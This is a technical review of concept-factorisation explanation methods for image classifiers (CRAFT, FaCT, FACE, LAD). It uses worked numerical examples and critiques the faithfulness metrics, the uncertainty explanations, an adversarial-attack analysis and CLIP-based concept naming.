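Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, a concept's contribution need not equal the effect of removing that concept. With B = 2, v = (0, 0, 1) and the reconstruction (2, 1, 1.5) from the running example, the inner product is 1.5 and the cosine is 0.56, so the output is 0.84.

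| | Contribution | Fall in output when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Concept 2 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Removing a concept also changes the cosine, which is held fixed when calculating the contributions. An exact sum alone doesn't establish that the contributions are faithful, because any rule can be made to produce one, for instance by dividing the logit in proportion to the concept strengths.

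The stronger evidence comes from deleting concepts on 400 ImageNet pictures. Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of gradient or Sobol index, especially at early layers. However, both alternatives were at a disadvantage. The gradient doesn't account for a concept's strength, and the Sobol estimate used 4 sets of masks instead of CRAFT's 32, because with at least 8,192 concepts even 4 sets required more than 32,000 runs per picture.

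At early layers, accuracy collapsed after the researchers deleted just a few concepts. These concepts were active in every picture, and the researchers suspect that they represent the average activation, which an autoencoder without biases has to rebuild from its concepts. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the collapse disappeared, and the contributions still gave the best ranking.

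For three architectures, FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below that of the same B-cos network without an autoencoder. This comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. Someone who has deployed an ordinary ResNet-50 would have to replace it to get these explanations.

FaCT uses one concept dictionary for all classes, whereas CRAFT uses a separate one for each class. Sharing the dictionary helps explain errors that involve two classes. When a picture of basketball was classified as volleyball, FaCT's concepts for balls, jerseys, shirts and limbs contributed to both logits. CRAFT's explanations of the two classes each contained a similar floor concept, but CRAFT did not link the two concepts.

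Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also report that FaCT's concepts are more consistent than CRAFT's. They use DINOv2 features to measure how similar the regions that activate a concept are, then subtract the score of a random concept. This measure favours shared concepts, because the random baseline is about zero across all pictures but 0.40 within a single class. A fox-head concept with an average similarity of 0.8 would score 0.8 in FaCT's shared dictionary but only 0.4 in a dictionary fitted to foxes.

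In the user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten pictures that most activated each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than single channels of a B-cos network. The study didn't include CRAFT or an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so it supports using a learned dictionary but doesn't show that exact contributions help people.

The volunteers saw some concepts with heatmaps and others without. Heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. But the researchers' plot covers only concepts that averaged at most 2.5 without heatmaps. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to get higher ratings from a new group anyway, and each version had only about four raters.

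### Explaining uncertainty instead of a class score

The Sobol index measures how masking a concept changes an output, and that output need not be a class score. Roberts et al. use it to find the concepts that make a classifier uncertain. In the running example, concept 2 narrows A's lead over B and so raises the entropy of the prediction from 0.84 to 0.96 bits. (Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes.)

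Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on each picture several times while randomly switching off some of its units, and compute the entropy of the average prediction.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to these uncertainties, and use them to convert a picture's uncertainty into its probability of belonging to the uncertain group.
3. Factorise activations from uncertain and certain pictures separately, which gives two dictionaries.
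4. Compute Sobol indices with the probability from step 2 as the output.

The repeated runs also separate two kinds of uncertainty. If half the runs give class A a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%, the average prediction is 50% and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each run has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between runs and are the epistemic uncertainty.

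In one example, a dog-breed classifier labelled a picture of a white wolf as a Samoyed. Concepts for a Samoyed's ears, face and legs explained the prediction, and concepts for a wolf's head, fur and legs explained the uncertainty.

To test whether such concepts are useful, Roberts et al. had a classifier reject the pictures whose predictions were most uncertain. In each set of 1,000 pictures, 40% belonged to classes absent from its training data. Ranking pictures by both uncertainty and whether their strongest concept came from the uncertain dictionary gave better accuracy overall than ranking by uncertainty alone, with p below 10⁻⁶ over 20 runs. Ranking by concepts alone helped at medium rejection rates but did worse at high ones.

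The aim of another experiment was to filter out pictures spoiled by blur or noise while keeping those of unfamiliar objects, which might be worth learning from. The table shows scores averaged over six kinds of distortion, with 100 being perfect.

| Ranking | Average score |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 79.9 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 78.5 |
| Sobol importance of noise concepts | 86.1 |
| Strength of noise concepts | 88.4 |

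The researchers trained a classifier on image patches to identify the noise, in place of a person who picks out the noise concepts by eye. This gave the concept methods help that the other methods lacked. The plain strengths also beat the Sobol indices. Roberts et al. suspect that masking one concept barely changes the uncertainty of a picture that is already very uncertain, which would make the index least informative for the pictures that most need explaining.

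They also applied the method to BERT, a language model that they had fine-tuned to predict occupations from biographies. The most important concept among uncertain "physician" predictions correlated only weakly with gender (0.3), so it evidently contained much besides gender. They removed this concept from the reconstruction and ran the original classification layers, which changed the labels of many professors and chiropractors whom the model had mistaken for physicians. A measure of gender bias improved by 0.0027, compared with the 0.0069 improvement that would have come from correcting every false "physician" prediction.

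### Factorising activations under attack

An adversarial attack alters a picture slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, often one the attacker has chosen. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* uses factorisation to study how these attacks affect a classifier's concepts. The researchers attacked five image classifiers, using 50 pictures from each of eight classes and targeting each of the other seven classes in turn. Three methods that adjust pixels throughout the picture produced 42,000 attacked pictures. A fourth set of pictures contained a visible patch designed to make the classifier answer "banana".

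The changes were larger in deeper layers. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked activations fell to nearly 0.2 under the two strongest attacks. The researchers then factorised clean and attacked pictures separately with ICE and matched the resulting directions. A strong attack that made ResNet-18 classify fire trucks as taxis produced a concept that they couldn't interpret, and the concept for the bottom of the cabin dropped from first to third in importance. A gentler attack left a counterpart for every concept but changed their order of importance.

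They conclude that attacks modify concepts, change their importance and sometimes replace them. The large fall in cosine similarity supports this, but the matched dictionaries are harder to interpret without knowing how much of the change exceeds NMF's ordinary variation between runs.

The researchers also factorised the perturbation itself, which for each picture is

g(attacked picture) − g(clean picture).

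Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the possible PCA directions accounted for half of the variance, depending on the network and the attack. The researchers take this to mean that a perturbation consists of a few meaningful directions. But accounting for 90% of the variance took up to 58% of the directions, which is far more than a few.

For NMF, they set the negative entries of the perturbation to zero and extracted three directions. They then moved clean activations along one direction at a time and ran the rest of the network. One or two directions typically raised the probability of the attacker's class and lowered that of the original, though more slowly than the full perturbation. The third usually strengthened the original class, perhaps because the negative entries were missing.

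The directions were similar across pixel attacks and starting classes when the target class was the same. In ResNet-50, attacks that changed the prediction from a vehicle, animal or fruit to a taxi formed two large groups of similar directions. This similarity is partly expected at this depth because only pooling and a linear layer follow. Any successful attack must raise the taxi logit relative to the others, and the linear layer's weights determine which directions do that.

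## Training the factors to preserve the output, 2025

Leaving out the residual can change a prediction, much like an unintended adversarial attack. In the running example, the activation is (1.9, 0.9, 1.7), the reconstruction is (2, 1, 1.5), and the logits of classes A and B equal channels 1 and 3. If class B's weight on channel 3 rises from 1 to 1.2, the classifier predicts B from the activation (2.04 against 1.9) but A from the reconstruction (2 against 1.8).

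| | Logit A | Logit B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1.9 | 2.04 | 53% |
| Reconstruction | 2.0 | 1.8 | 45% |

The dictionary, the concept row and the residual are the same as before, but the classifier now predicts B from the activation and A from the reconstruction. An explanation based on the reconstruction would explain the wrong class.

For any linear head, subtracting the original logits from the recomputed ones gives

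(UWᵀH + b) − (AH + b) = (UWᵀ − A)H.

Only the part of the residual that H is sensitive to matters. The error in channel 2 has no effect because neither class uses that channel. An error that changes every logit by the same amount doesn't matter either. A reconstruction of (2.5, 5.9, 2.2) would raise both logits by 0.6 and keep B ahead by 0.14, even though it is about 20 times as far from the activation as the actual reconstruction.

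The number of classes therefore affects how much of the residual can change the predicted probabilities. With four classes, the probabilities depend on only three differences between logits, so in a layer with 512 channels, errors in at least 509 dimensions have no effect. With 1,000 classes, the columns of H normally span the whole layer, so almost any error has some effect, though often a small one.

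### The FACE objective

Bhusal and colleagues presented FACE, short for "faithful automatic concept extraction", at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It adds the head to the factorisation:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F + λ KL(p ‖ q) over all U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Here p contains the classifier's original probabilities and q those recomputed from the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for one input is

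KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …, with one term per class.

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal, and large if q is low for a class where p is high. In the example it is 0.014. The user chooses λ, which sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reconstruction error. FACE uses only the classifier's own predictions, not the true labels that Yeh and colleagues used to train their concepts.

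The derivative of the divergence with respect to the recomputed logits is q − p. For a reconstructed row â = uWᵀ and a linear head, the gradient of the objective is therefore

(â − a) + λ(q − p)Hᵀ.

The first term moves the reconstruction towards the activation. The second changes it to correct the probabilities, which in the example means decreasing channel 1 and increasing channel 3.

With the running dictionary held fixed, the concept row (0.86, 0.69) gives the reconstruction (1.72, 1.38, 1.55) and logits of 1.72 and 1.86. Class B again leads by 0.14, so the probabilities match the original ones exactly, but the residual's length rises from 0.245 to 0.53. FACE could also change the dictionary, which might shorten the residual.

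How far the factors move towards such a solution depends on λ. In this example, with the dictionary fixed, λ must exceed about 11 for the prediction to return to B. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the penalty changes the gap between the logits by less than a millionth.

The same λ can also balance the two terms differently in different networks. Multiplying all the activations by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 leaves the classifier's predictions and the divergence unchanged, but makes the reconstruction term 100 times as large.

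### Fitting the factors

Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates don't apply to this objective, because the new term depends on the head. Bhusal and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which takes a small step against the gradient and then sets any negative entries of U and W to zero. They prove that this converges to a stationary point if the steps are small enough. The proof doesn't cover their implementation, which uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry, and stops when the loss changes by less than 0.001.

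NNDSVD initialises the factors. It computes singular vectors of A and keeps only their positive or negative parts, so both factors start non-negative. The first singular vector of a non-negative matrix needs no trimming and usually lies close to the average activation.

The rest follows CRAFT, with crops of 64 pixels and 25 concepts per class. For 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the fit took about 26 seconds on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, after 6 seconds of preparation.

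### How far reconstruction error limits the change

Bhusal and colleagues argue that a low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". They start from a first-order expansion, which they print as

h(A′) − h(A) ≈ ∇h(A′) · (A − A′),

where A′ is the reconstruction. The sign is wrong. In the example, B's logit falls by 0.24, but the printed formula gives 1.2 × (1.7 − 1.5) = +0.24. The last bracket should be A′ − A, which is how they define the error in the worked case that follows. The slip doesn't affect their argument, which concerns only the size of the change.

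An explanation concerns a single trained classifier with fixed weights, so the inequality of Kůr and colleagues limits how much a given reconstruction error can change its logits. Across different classifiers, a tiny error can change the probabilities by an arbitrarily large amount if the head's weights, or a factor that scales its logits, are large enough.

One can extend this limit to the divergence. Let R be the largest logit error minus the smallest, counting signs. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, implies that

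KL(p ‖ q) ≤ R²/8.

In the example, the logit errors are +0.1 and −0.24, so R = 0.34 and the limit is 0.0145, just above the actual divergence of 0.0144. For a linear head, the reconstruction error limits how much the predictions can change, because R is at most the length of the residual times the greatest distance between two columns of H. Here that product is 0.245 × 1.56 = 0.38, which limits the divergence to about 0.018.

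This limit on how far the output can change is too loose to be of much use at the reconstruction errors that FACE, CRAFT and ICE reach in practice. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE has a mean squared error of 0.497 per channel, which over 512 channels gives a residual of length about 16. If the weights of two classes differed by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits could change by up to about 16, enough to reverse almost any prediction. The reason to include the classifier's head in the objective is therefore that ordinary NMF, although its error does limit the change in output, doesn't favour errors that preserve the output over errors that change it.

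In a 2026 paper, Akash and colleagues, including Bhusal, leave out the output term, relying on the fact that a small reconstruction error limits how much the logits can change. They report that minimising this error alone preserves accuracy.

### What the Pinsker bound guarantees

The theoretical support for the KL term is Pinsker's inequality,

|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … ≤ √(2 KL(p ‖ q)).

In the example, the sum on the left is 0.1696 and the limit is 0.1698, so the inequality holds and its two sides are nearly equal. The prediction still changed from B to A. A small divergence guarantees the same top class only if the limit is smaller than the top class's lead over the runner-up. That lead was 7 percentage points, so the guarantee would have required a divergence below about 0.0024.

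FACE's average divergence on ResNet-34 and ImageNet is 0.220, so the inequality limits the average sum to 0.66. This means that, on average, up to a third of the probability could move from some classes to others. If the classifier is already confident, most of its predictions can stay the same after such a shift, but its confidence in the next most likely classes may change a great deal.

The guarantee also covers only the concept rows and dictionary for which the divergence was measured. A new picture needs a new concept row. If the user finds it with NNLS, as in CRAFT, the fit doesn't use the head. In the example, NNLS would replace the row (0.86, 0.69) with (1, 0.5), and the prediction would change to A again. The same problem could affect the insertion and deletion tests. Bhusal and colleagues fit one concept row per crop but define the tests for concept rows at every grid position.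 They have to compute those rows separately after the fit, and they don't say how.

They also claim that the KL term makes the classifier almost linear in the concept strengths, because it keeps the softmax where "its nonlinearity is negligible", but this doesn't follow. The divergence compares the probabilities at the activation with those at its reconstruction, whereas linearity depends on how the probabilities change as the strengths move away from their values at the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction would reduce the divergence to zero without making the softmax any more linear.

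A linear approximation of the class probabilities can be far off even when the divergence is zero. In the example, if all the head's weights are multiplied by 10 and the concept row is (0.86, 0.69), the divergence is still zero, and the activation and the reconstruction both give class B a probability of 80%. A linear approximation at this point predicts that removing concept 2 would lower the probability of B to −51%, but the true result is 0.1%. The logits, however, are linear in the concept strengths whenever the head is linear, with or without a KL term.

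### Results on ten ImageNet classes

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on two networks, ResNet-34 and the smaller MobileNetV2. They used 10 classes from ImageNet, five from COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and four from CelebA (photographs of celebrities, here sorted by hair colour or hat). The table shows their average results for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, across 10,000 pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. Lower is better for the first two measures.

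| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| KL divergence | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Insertion score | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Deletion score | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| Gini index of importance | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.895 |

ICE has the smallest reconstruction error and the largest divergence, and FACE has the reverse, so the two measures can disagree. FACE's divergence is only 8% lower than CRAFT's here. FACE had the lowest divergence in all six combinations of network and data, and its divergence was up to 86% lower than CRAFT's, for MobileNetV2 on CelebA.

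The differences were larger for some classes. On COCO's "train" class, the classifier recognised all the original pictures and all of FACE's reconstructions, but only 40% of CRAFT's. For "English springer", a dog breed, all three methods kept the label, but ICE and CRAFT considerably changed the other probabilities, which label agreement does not measure.

The low divergence isn't independent evidence for FACE, because FACE minimises it directly and the other methods don't. The deletion score, which here tracks accuracy instead of a class score, is a better test:

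deletion score = [(acc₀ − acc₁) + … + (acc₀ − acc_r)] / (r + 1),

where acc_k is the accuracy after removing k concepts. FACE's score of 0.891 means that accuracy averaged about 7% over the 25 steps, if it began at 100%.

However, the score depends partly on fidelity. CRAFT's reconstruction for "train" started at 40% accuracy, so its deletion score couldn't exceed 0.38, however well its concepts were ranked. FACE starts at 100%, where the highest possible score is 0.96. Some of FACE's lead may therefore come from better reconstructions rather than better concepts or a better ranking.

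Using only correctly classified pictures also leaves out the classifier's mistakes, which are often where an explanation is most useful. CRAFT's procedure deliberately includes them. FACE might preserve wrong predictions equally well, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Whether the KL term caused the improvement

Bhusal and colleagues report that a small penalty, such as the λ = 10⁻⁵ they used, improves insertion and deletion scores on both ImageNet and COCO, and that these scores fall sharply once λ reaches about 1,000. But another of their experiments, with the same network, number of images and rank, casts doubt on the penalty's role.

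| λ | KL divergence | Total change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.769 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 | 1.545 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.867 | 1.580 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.258 | 1.364 |

The divergence is the same at λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is effectively absent, as at 10⁻⁵. This is expected, because at λ = 10⁻⁵ the reconstruction term in the printed objective is already nearly 60 million times as large as the penalty. If the code averages the error over channels, the ratio is still more than 100,000.

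When the penalty becomes large enough to matter, the divergence rises, although a larger penalty should lower it. Let R₁ and K₁ be the reconstruction term and the divergence of the best solution at λ₁, and R₂ and K₂ those at a larger λ₂. Since each solution is the best for its own λ,

R₁ + λ₁K₁ ≤ R₂ + λ₁K₂ and R₂ + λ₂K₂ ≤ R₁ + λ₂K₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(K₂ − K₁) ≤ 0, so K₂ can't be larger than K₁. The optimiser must therefore have stopped far from the best solution, unless the researchers measured the divergence after fitting the concept rows again. They suspect that matching the probabilities of 1,000 classes at once is hard, and a λ of 10⁵ or more did work on CelebA, which has four classes. CelebA is a much easier case because its 25 concepts have to match only three differences between logits.

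This table is also inconsistent with the main results, which give a divergence of 0.220 for what appears to be the same setting. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The starting point had a much larger effect than the penalty. For the class "golf", Bhusal and colleagues compared NNDSVD with a random start.

| | Random start | NNDSVD |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| KL divergence | 1.49 | 0.09 |
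| Insertion score | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Deletion score | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Gini index | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The random start gave a deletion score below ICE's average. FACE also had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six main comparisons. Adding a penalty can't lower the smallest error NMF can reach, so CRAFT must have used a worse solution or different data, and either difference would be unrelated to the KL term.

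Some evidence, however, suggests that the output term does have an influence. When the researchers replaced the divergence with the squared error of the logits, the deletion score fell from 0.891 to 0.824, and reversing the order of p and q gave 0.875. The choice of term would hardly matter if it had no influence, though they don't report the λ used for each. Even the worst variant beat CRAFT's 0.752. A direct test would run FACE at λ = 0 and λ = 10⁻⁵ from the same NNDSVD start and compare insertion and deletion scores on pictures that neither fit had used.

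### One dominant concept

The insertion score is the area under the accuracy curve. With 25 concepts, a method that recovers full accuracy from its top concept alone would score 0.98. FACE's score of 0.969 means the top concept alone was enough to classify at least 72% of the pictures correctly, assuming an empty reconstruction never gets the right label.

The Gini index also suggests that importance is concentrated in a few concepts. It measures how unequally importance is distributed, and with 25 concepts its maximum is 0.96, which it reaches when one concept has all the importance. FACE scored 0.947 on COCO with ResNet-34, which implies that the top concept has at least 84% of the total. Part of this concentration comes from the Sobol index, which squares the contributions when the head is linear, but the squaring affects the insertion score only through the ranking of the concepts.

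Bhusal and colleagues favour a high Gini index because short explanations are easier to understand. But the index can also be high because one direction close to the class's average activation dominates, as in the zebra example above. The user then learns little beyond the name of the class. NNDSVD starts with a direction of roughly this kind, which could explain why it raised both the deletion score and the Gini index. Measuring the cosine between each class's top concept and its average activation would test this.

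The effect of the rank is harder to judge for a similar reason. The researchers tried ranks from 5 to 50, and insertion and deletion scores improved up to 25 concepts, then levelled off. But the highest possible deletion score also rises with the rank, from 0.83 with 5 concepts to 0.96 with 25 and 0.98 with 50, so some of the early improvement and levelling off would occur even if the extra concepts did nothing.

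### Matching outputs and explaining them

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025) raises a more general objection to insertion and deletion tests. It shows that such scores can be maximised by changes that preserve the output but make the network compute it through different feature detectors. FACE is less exposed to this than a method that changes the picture, because only pooling and a linear layer follow the activations it factorises. But different activation patterns can still give the same logits, as the distant reconstruction (2.5, 5.9, 2.2) showed for the probabilities. The reconstruction term discourages such solutions, so a large λ increases the risk.

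Bhusal and colleagues sometimes infer more from a concept's rank than their tests support. For CelebA's "gray hair" class, the top concept showed hair with CRAFT, the forehead with ICE and facial features with FACE. They conclude that the classifier relies on facial features. But different dictionaries can preserve the same predictions while dividing them among different concepts. A better test would be to cover the hair in some pictures and the face in others, then run the whole classifier on them.

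They acknowledge that they did no study with people and that the KL term could affect how understandable the concepts are. They also say that FACE is suitable only for convolutional networks, and their conference slides list vision transformers and the removal of spurious features as future work. The small number of classes is less of a concern now, because FACE still had the highest deletion score when Akash and colleagues compared it with three other methods on 500 ImageNet classes.

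## Fixing named concepts before factorising, 2026

ICE, CRAFT and FACE return numbered concepts that a person has to name afterwards. People often choose different names for the same concept, as Ghorbani and colleagues found with ACE. In July 2026, Akash and colleagues proposed choosing the names first. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), fixes the coefficient matrix U in advance and learns only the dictionary W.

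*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) had fixed the other factor, the dictionary. SpLiCE explains CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors in a common space and scores how well they match. Its dictionary consists of CLIP's own text vectors, so every direction has a name, and the method only has to find a few non-negative strengths for each picture. An ordinary image classifier has no text vectors, so LAD brings in the names through the strengths.

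### From a class name to a dictionary

LAD processes each class separately:

1. Ask a language model (GPT-4o mini) for 25 visual descriptions of two or three words each, such as "pointy ears" for a cat, without using the class name.
2. Discard generic terms and near-duplicates, rank the rest by how well CLIP matches them to pictures of the class, and ask for more until there are 25.
3. Make 49 copies of each training picture, each with a small red circle at a different position on a 7 × 7 grid.
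4. Score every copy against every description, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two.
5. Arrange the scores in a matrix with one row per grid position and one column per description. This is U.
6. Find the dictionary W ≥ 0 that minimises ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F, where A also has one row per position.

With U fixed, step 6 is a convex problem. It has only one solution if no column of U is a combination of the others. LAD therefore avoids NMF's dependence on the starting point, as long as the descriptions and scores stay the same. The fit takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE, but LAD also needs about 6 seconds for the CLIP scores and 15 for the descriptions.

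For a new picture, LAD solves an NNLS problem at each position, multiplies the resulting concept rows by Wᵀ, pools the reconstruction and passes it to the unchanged head. It doesn't use CLIP for any of these steps. The concept strengths it finds this way can be very different from the scores used to name the concepts.

Suppose a picture of a cat has the activation (2, 0, 1) at the ears and (0, 2, 1) at the muzzle. CLIP scores the ears 0.3 for "pointy ears" and 0.2 for "long whiskers", and the muzzle 0.2 and 0.3. The best dictionary for these scores has the directions (4.62, 0, 2) for "pointy ears" and (0, 4.62, 2) for "long whiskers". If the activation (2, 0, 1) appears in a new picture, NNLS gives it a strength of 0.44 for "pointy ears" and 0.01 for "long whiskers".

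The refit has turned a 3 to 2 ratio between CLIP scores into an almost total split. If CLIP had wrongly swapped the scores for the two positions, the directions would have swapped names and the cat's ears would have a strength of 0.44 for "long whiskers", but the reconstruction and the logits would be the same. So the names depend on fairly small differences between CLIP scores, and the refit can make a wrong name look as clear-cut as a right one.

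### How well CLIP recognises parts

Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, introduced the red circles and found that they direct CLIP to a region better than cropping does. The circles worked reliably only in large models. When CLIP had to match the names of birds' body parts to marked locations, the best model placed 58% of the names correctly. ViT-B/16, the version that LAD uses, placed 22%, compared with 8% for guessing.

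Fitting W to many pictures should average out random errors in the scores, but it can't remove consistent ones. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) found a consistent error by comparing CLIP's scores for a part across three groups of pictures: pictures of a class that normally has the part, with the part showing; pictures of the same class without the part showing; and pictures of another class that never has it.

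| Pictures | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |

CLIP's score depended mostly on whether the class usually has the part, and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. Pictures without the part scored higher in 40% of comparisons on ImageNet and in 50% on birds, where the score was no better than guessing. This is a serious problem for LAD, because it fits each dictionary to pictures of one class. However, the test used whole pictures without circles, and circles may help.

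*Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on a set of pet pictures fell from 88% with class names to 15% with only descriptions of parts. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since many breeds have the same parts. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) finds that concrete words contribute more to CLIP's matching score than abstract ones. LAD's vocabularies contain both concrete terms, such as "yellow peel", and abstract ones, such as "cold blooded".

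### Results on ImageNet and Places365

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with the three older methods on a ResNet-34 with 500 ImageNet classes, and on a ResNet-50 with 364 kinds of place from Places365. They left out one kind of place because the classifier never recognised it. Each method used 25 concepts per class. In the table, "agreement" means label agreement.

| | Agreement, ImageNet | Insertion | Deletion | Agreement, Places365 | Insertion | Deletion |
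|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD leads on insertion and FACE on deletion. Akash and colleagues say FACE leads on deletion because it can use any direction that affects the output, including ones nobody could name. LAD's result is still impressive because LAD doesn't use the head when it fits the dictionary and can't adjust the strengths during the fit.

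High agreement is weaker evidence, as the zebra example showed. LAD's insertion score also suggests that one direction dominates. If the score is calculated as in FACE, 0.973 means that the top concept alone restores the label for at least about 82% of pictures.

As with FACE, the highest possible scores rise with the number of concepts. Akash and colleagues report that both scores improve steadily as the vocabulary grows, and conclude that a larger vocabulary makes the dictionary more expressive. The table includes the maximum scores for comparison.

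| Concepts | Insertion | Maximum | Deletion | Maximum | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.909 | 1.477 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.962 | 1.483 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 1.543 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.990 | 1.382 |

Most of the improvement in insertion comes from the rising maximum. The reconstruction error barely changes between 10 and 25 concepts, rises at 50, and is only 6% lower at 100 than at 10, although a more expressive dictionary should also reconstruct the activations better.

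On four other networks, LAD and FACE had similar agreement and insertion scores, except on MobileNetV3, a small network. LAD's deletion score there was 0.946, compared with 0.804 for CRAFT and 0.781 for FACE. The researchers suggest that the fixed names stabilise the factorisation. But CRAFT's reconstructions kept only 83.9% of the labels on MobileNetV3, so its deletion score couldn't exceed about 0.81. CRAFT's ranking was therefore nearly perfect by this measure, and its poor reconstructions account for almost all of the gap between it and LAD.

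### Medical pictures and a transformer

The medical test used photographs of the retina and a DenseNet-121 trained to recognise four eye diseases and normal eyes. BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, scored the descriptions. All four methods had an insertion score of 0.980. The deletion scores were 0.954 for LAD, 0.863 for FACE, 0.850 for CRAFT and 0.455 for ICE.

Akash and colleagues attribute LAD's lead to the small, well-defined regions in which these diseases are visible. In one example, the map for "drusen-like structures" correctly covers the yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration. With every method, however, the top concept alone restores practically every label, and with LAD, removing that concept leaves at most about a fifth of the labels correct. A list of named findings would therefore be misleading, because the prediction depends almost entirely on one concept.

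LAD also had the highest deletion score on photographs of skin lesions, but it was only 0.418. The named concepts mostly marked the edge of the lesion, whereas dermatologists give more weight to the pattern inside it. The researchers suggest that deleting the edge concepts leaves the evidence inside the lesion intact. That explanation doesn't fit the test well, because the reconstruction contains only the concepts, and the top one alone restores nearly every label. Probably either several differently named concepts each carry enough evidence for the diagnosis, or the head's constants favour some classes even when no concepts are left.

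On a vision transformer, insertion was 0.98 and deletion 0.02. The transformer's head reads a separate summary token, which LAD left unchanged, so the prediction hardly depended on the concepts in either test. The maps were also vague. For an elephant, the "large ears" map covered the whole head. Akash and colleagues present this as a negative result.

### Removing the language anchor

To test whether the descriptions matter, the researchers replaced the fixed scores with learned strengths, which turns LAD back into ordinary NMF on the same activations. Agreement stayed at 1.000 and insertion fell from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language guides the factorisation to directions that are important for the classifier's predictions.

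Fixing U changes the dictionary a great deal in this experiment, but the experiment doesn't show that the meaning of the descriptions is responsible, because it compares meaningful fixed scores only with no fixed scores. The starting point could also contribute to the change, as it did for FACE, so a fair comparison requires giving the NMF version a good starting point.

LAD's evaluation lacks a control with irrelevant descriptions. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a related kind of model in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They found that linear concept bottleneck models reach more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes even when the "concepts" are random strings or terms from Roman law, and they argue that comparisons with irrelevant concepts should be standard practice. Those models train a new classifier, which can compensate for a bad vocabulary. LAD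 keeps the old head, but its NNLS step fits new strengths to whatever dictionary the descriptions produced.

Irrelevant descriptions will probably do fairly well if scores vary little between circled copies. In the ImageNet test by Kazmierczak and colleagues, scores for pictures that showed the part averaged 19.35 with a standard deviation of 1.93. With similarly small variation between circled copies, the columns of U would be nearly constant, and W would mainly divide the class's average activation among the 25 names. A direction that gets a large part of this average could then restore the label under any name. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025), whose concept maps LAD adapts, reduces this problem by subtracting each concept's mean score and cubing the result, which emphasises strong matches. LAD uses the scores without these adjustments.

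### Evidence that a name is right

Swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "long whiskers" after the fit would not change the agreement, insertion or deletion scores, because none of these measures uses the words. The case for the names therefore depends on the CLIP scores and the example heatmaps.

Akash and colleagues also compared the concept scores before and after fitting on 50 pictures. The CLIP scores were fairly uniform across concepts, while the fitted strengths were much more spread out. They take this as evidence that the classifier's own representation, rather than CLIP, determines which concepts survive. But this conflicts with their claim that the names are built in. A concept got its name because its CLIP scores followed a certain pattern, so the further its fitted strengths move from that pattern, the less reason there is to keep the name. Correlating each concept's CLIP scores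 with its fitted strengths on new pictures would show which names to doubt.

The LAD paper also argues that names make concepts consistent between pictures. The concept "maple neck" marked the neck of the guitar in every example, while FACE's top concept marked different regions. However, FACE also keeps its dictionary fixed, so its concept 1 is the same direction in every picture. If LAD's maps are more consistent, the cause is a better dictionary, since replacing the names with numbers would not change the maps.

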